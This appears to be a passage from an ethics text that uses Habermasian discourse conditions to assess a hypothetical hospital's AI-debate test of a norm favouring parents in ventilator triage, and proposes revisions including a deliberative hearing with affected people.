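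Some evidence supports the paralysed man's fear. Mor, Peled-Raz and colleagues (2026), in *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization*, asked 125 Israeli doctors and medical students to rank eight imaginary patients for ventilators. All were 50-year-old men with pneumonia, and they differed only in whether they were paralysed, had children and had a job. Most participants (61.6%) at least once ranked a paralysed man below an otherwise identical man who could walk. Those who gave more weight to patients' social and family roles were more likely to do so. But the measure of this weight combined being a father with contribution to society, being a burden and the paralysis itself, so the study can't show that considering parenthood alone disadvantages disabled patients.

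Since one well-founded refusal defeats a norm under (U), these two refusals matter more than the 28 wins. But not every refusal is well founded. Habermas (1998) writes that agreement also depends on people getting beyond an egocentric point of view. If the sister had said only that she wanted a bed for herself, the others could have set her refusal aside, but her actual reason applies to anyone who cares for an adult.

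The same test applies to the people who accepted. The father can only gain from the norm, so his acceptance means little until he says whether he would still accept it if he had no children. The childless man's acceptance is better evidence because he might have to give up a bed.

The six responses show that not everyone affected agrees yet to the norm as the hospital worded it, and that the debates missed at least two serious objections. They do not show that the norm is invalid, because the objectors haven't heard any reply and might accept one. They also do not show that a third of all affected people would reject it, because the hospital chose the six for their differences, not as a representative sample.

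Six acceptances would not have shown that the norm satisfies (U) either. If one affected person in ten had a good objection, six people chosen at random would include no one with that objection about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). As in the earlier calculation with ten groups, a norm can be widely accepted even though some affected people have good reason to refuse it.

### The conditions

To check sincerity, the reviewer asks the model 20 times, outside any debate, whether the norm is right, and 18 of the answers are yes. The reviewer can now assess the debates against each condition.

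| Condition | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question concerns a moral norm | Met | The norm needs the acceptance of anyone who might require a bed |
| Affected people take part | Violated | None of them could speak in the debates, and the six readers saw the transcripts only afterwards |
| The debaters have equal rights | Partly met | Both had three turns, but only the second speaker could make a final statement without a reply |
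| The options are open | Violated | The hospital wrote the norm, and nobody could propose another |
| The speakers are sincere | Violated | The attacker argued against a norm that the model usually supports, and the judges did not know this |
| Only the better reasons decide | Partly met | The judges had nothing to gain or fear, but the defender won more often when it had the last word |
| The participants seek agreement | Violated | A debater could gain only by its opponent's loss, and neither side ever conceded |

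The table leaves out the six readers' acceptances and refusals because it assesses the debates rather than the norm. The most serious failures were excluding affected people and fixing the options, because they explain how the debates could miss both objections. The attacker's insincerity probably did less harm, since the judges could assess for themselves its argument for drawing lots.

### Three revisions

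The hospital can begin by letting the debaters choose their sides before it mentions a judge or a reward. If each copy independently supports the norm 90% of the time, both will support it in 81% of debates and they will disagree in only 18%. Even then, their disagreement means little, because the opposing copy would probably support the norm if asked again. The hospital therefore replaces the attacker with a declared critic, as suggested earlier, and has both copies write their statements at the same time.

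Sincerity changes from violated to partly met rather than met, because consistent answers do not prove sincerity. The debaters' rights are now equal, so that entry changes to met. Affected people still can't take part, the options are still fixed, and the reward is still zero-sum. The entry on reasons remains partly met, because speaking order was only one of the things that might have swayed the judges. The drawbacks are that no debater argues that the hospital should reject the norm, neither debater can answer the other's closing statement, and the new results will not be comparable with the original 70%.

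The second revision lets either debater propose an amended norm. The judge may adopt it instead of choosing a winner, in which case the debate counts as a draw. This option may achieve nothing by itself, because the model overlooked adult dependants in the original debates, so the hospital also gives both debaters the two objections. The critic might then propose this norm: "When two patients have an equal chance of survival, hospitals may favour the one who cares daily for a child or for an adult who could not manage alone."

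If the critic wins as rarely as the attacker did, its expected payoff is −0.4, as in the earlier example, so a draw would be better for it. The defender's expected payoff is +0.4, which gives it reason to resist any amendment, even a good one. The entry on options changes only to "partly met" because the debate still starts from the hospital's own norm. The entry on seeking agreement stays at "violated" because the critic may propose an amendment only to avoid losing. Affected people have now supplied two reasons, but they can't respond to how the debaters interpret those reasons, so the entry on affected people doesn't change either.

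The hospital has to pay for a new set of debates, because nobody has yet tested the amended norm. The amendment answers the sister's objection but strengthens the paralysed man's, because staff would have to find out who depends on whom and would have more opportunities to judge patients by their family lives.

The third revision is a hearing at which the two objectors discuss the amended norm with the other four readers and two doctors. *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a real model, in which 47 Canadians spent a day learning about intensive-care priorities from experts and returned a week later to deliberate. Participants generally rejected judging patients by their social value, and only a few wanted priority for parents or carers. Chan and colleagues' survey found much more support for such priority, but the two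 studies asked different questions in different countries, so deliberation may not explain the difference. Some participants changed their minds between the two days. One who had completely opposed a lottery came to think it might be the fairest method because it ignores social factors, although most participants saw a lottery as a last resort.

At the hospital's hearing, the sister accepts the amended norm. The paralysed man still rejects it and proposes a lottery for patients with equal chances. After listening to him, the nurse agrees. She thinks staff would find it easier to ignore family life altogether than to consider only one part of it. This is plausible, because in the simulation described in *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, whenever participants brought up such personal circumstances, they immediately mentioned that the guidelines prohibited considering them.

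The entry on affected people changes to partly met, because some of them have now spoken and answered one another. The entry on seeking agreement also changes to partly met, because the people at the hearing could change their minds without losing anything, as the nurse did. The findings on sincerity and on what persuaded the judges stay the same. Most importantly, the hospital still does not have everyone's agreement. It can either debate the lottery next or adopt the amended norm and admit that a serious objection remains.

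The hearing is the most demanding revision. In Canada, each participant spent about twelve hours, and the organisers needed eight experts and sixteen facilitators. Of the 60 people recruited, 13 did not take part, mostly because bad weather disrupted their internet connections. Some participants at first tried to avoid the subject. A hospital would have to hold its hearing well before beds ran short, and would be asking a paralysed man to explain to strangers why his life should count as much as a parent's.

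### What a reviewer could write

The revisions do not change what the hospital may claim on the basis of the original 40 debates. A careful reviewer could put this sentence in a report about their verdict:

Forty people each judged one debate between two copies of an AI model on whether hospitals may favour patients with dependent children. Twenty-eight chose the side defending this norm, which won 17 of 20 debates when it spoke second and 11 of 20 when it spoke first. These results are some evidence that the case for the norm can withstand the objections the model raised. But two of six affected readers rejected the norm for serious reasons that neither side had considered, so the hospital cannot claim that everyone affected could accept it.
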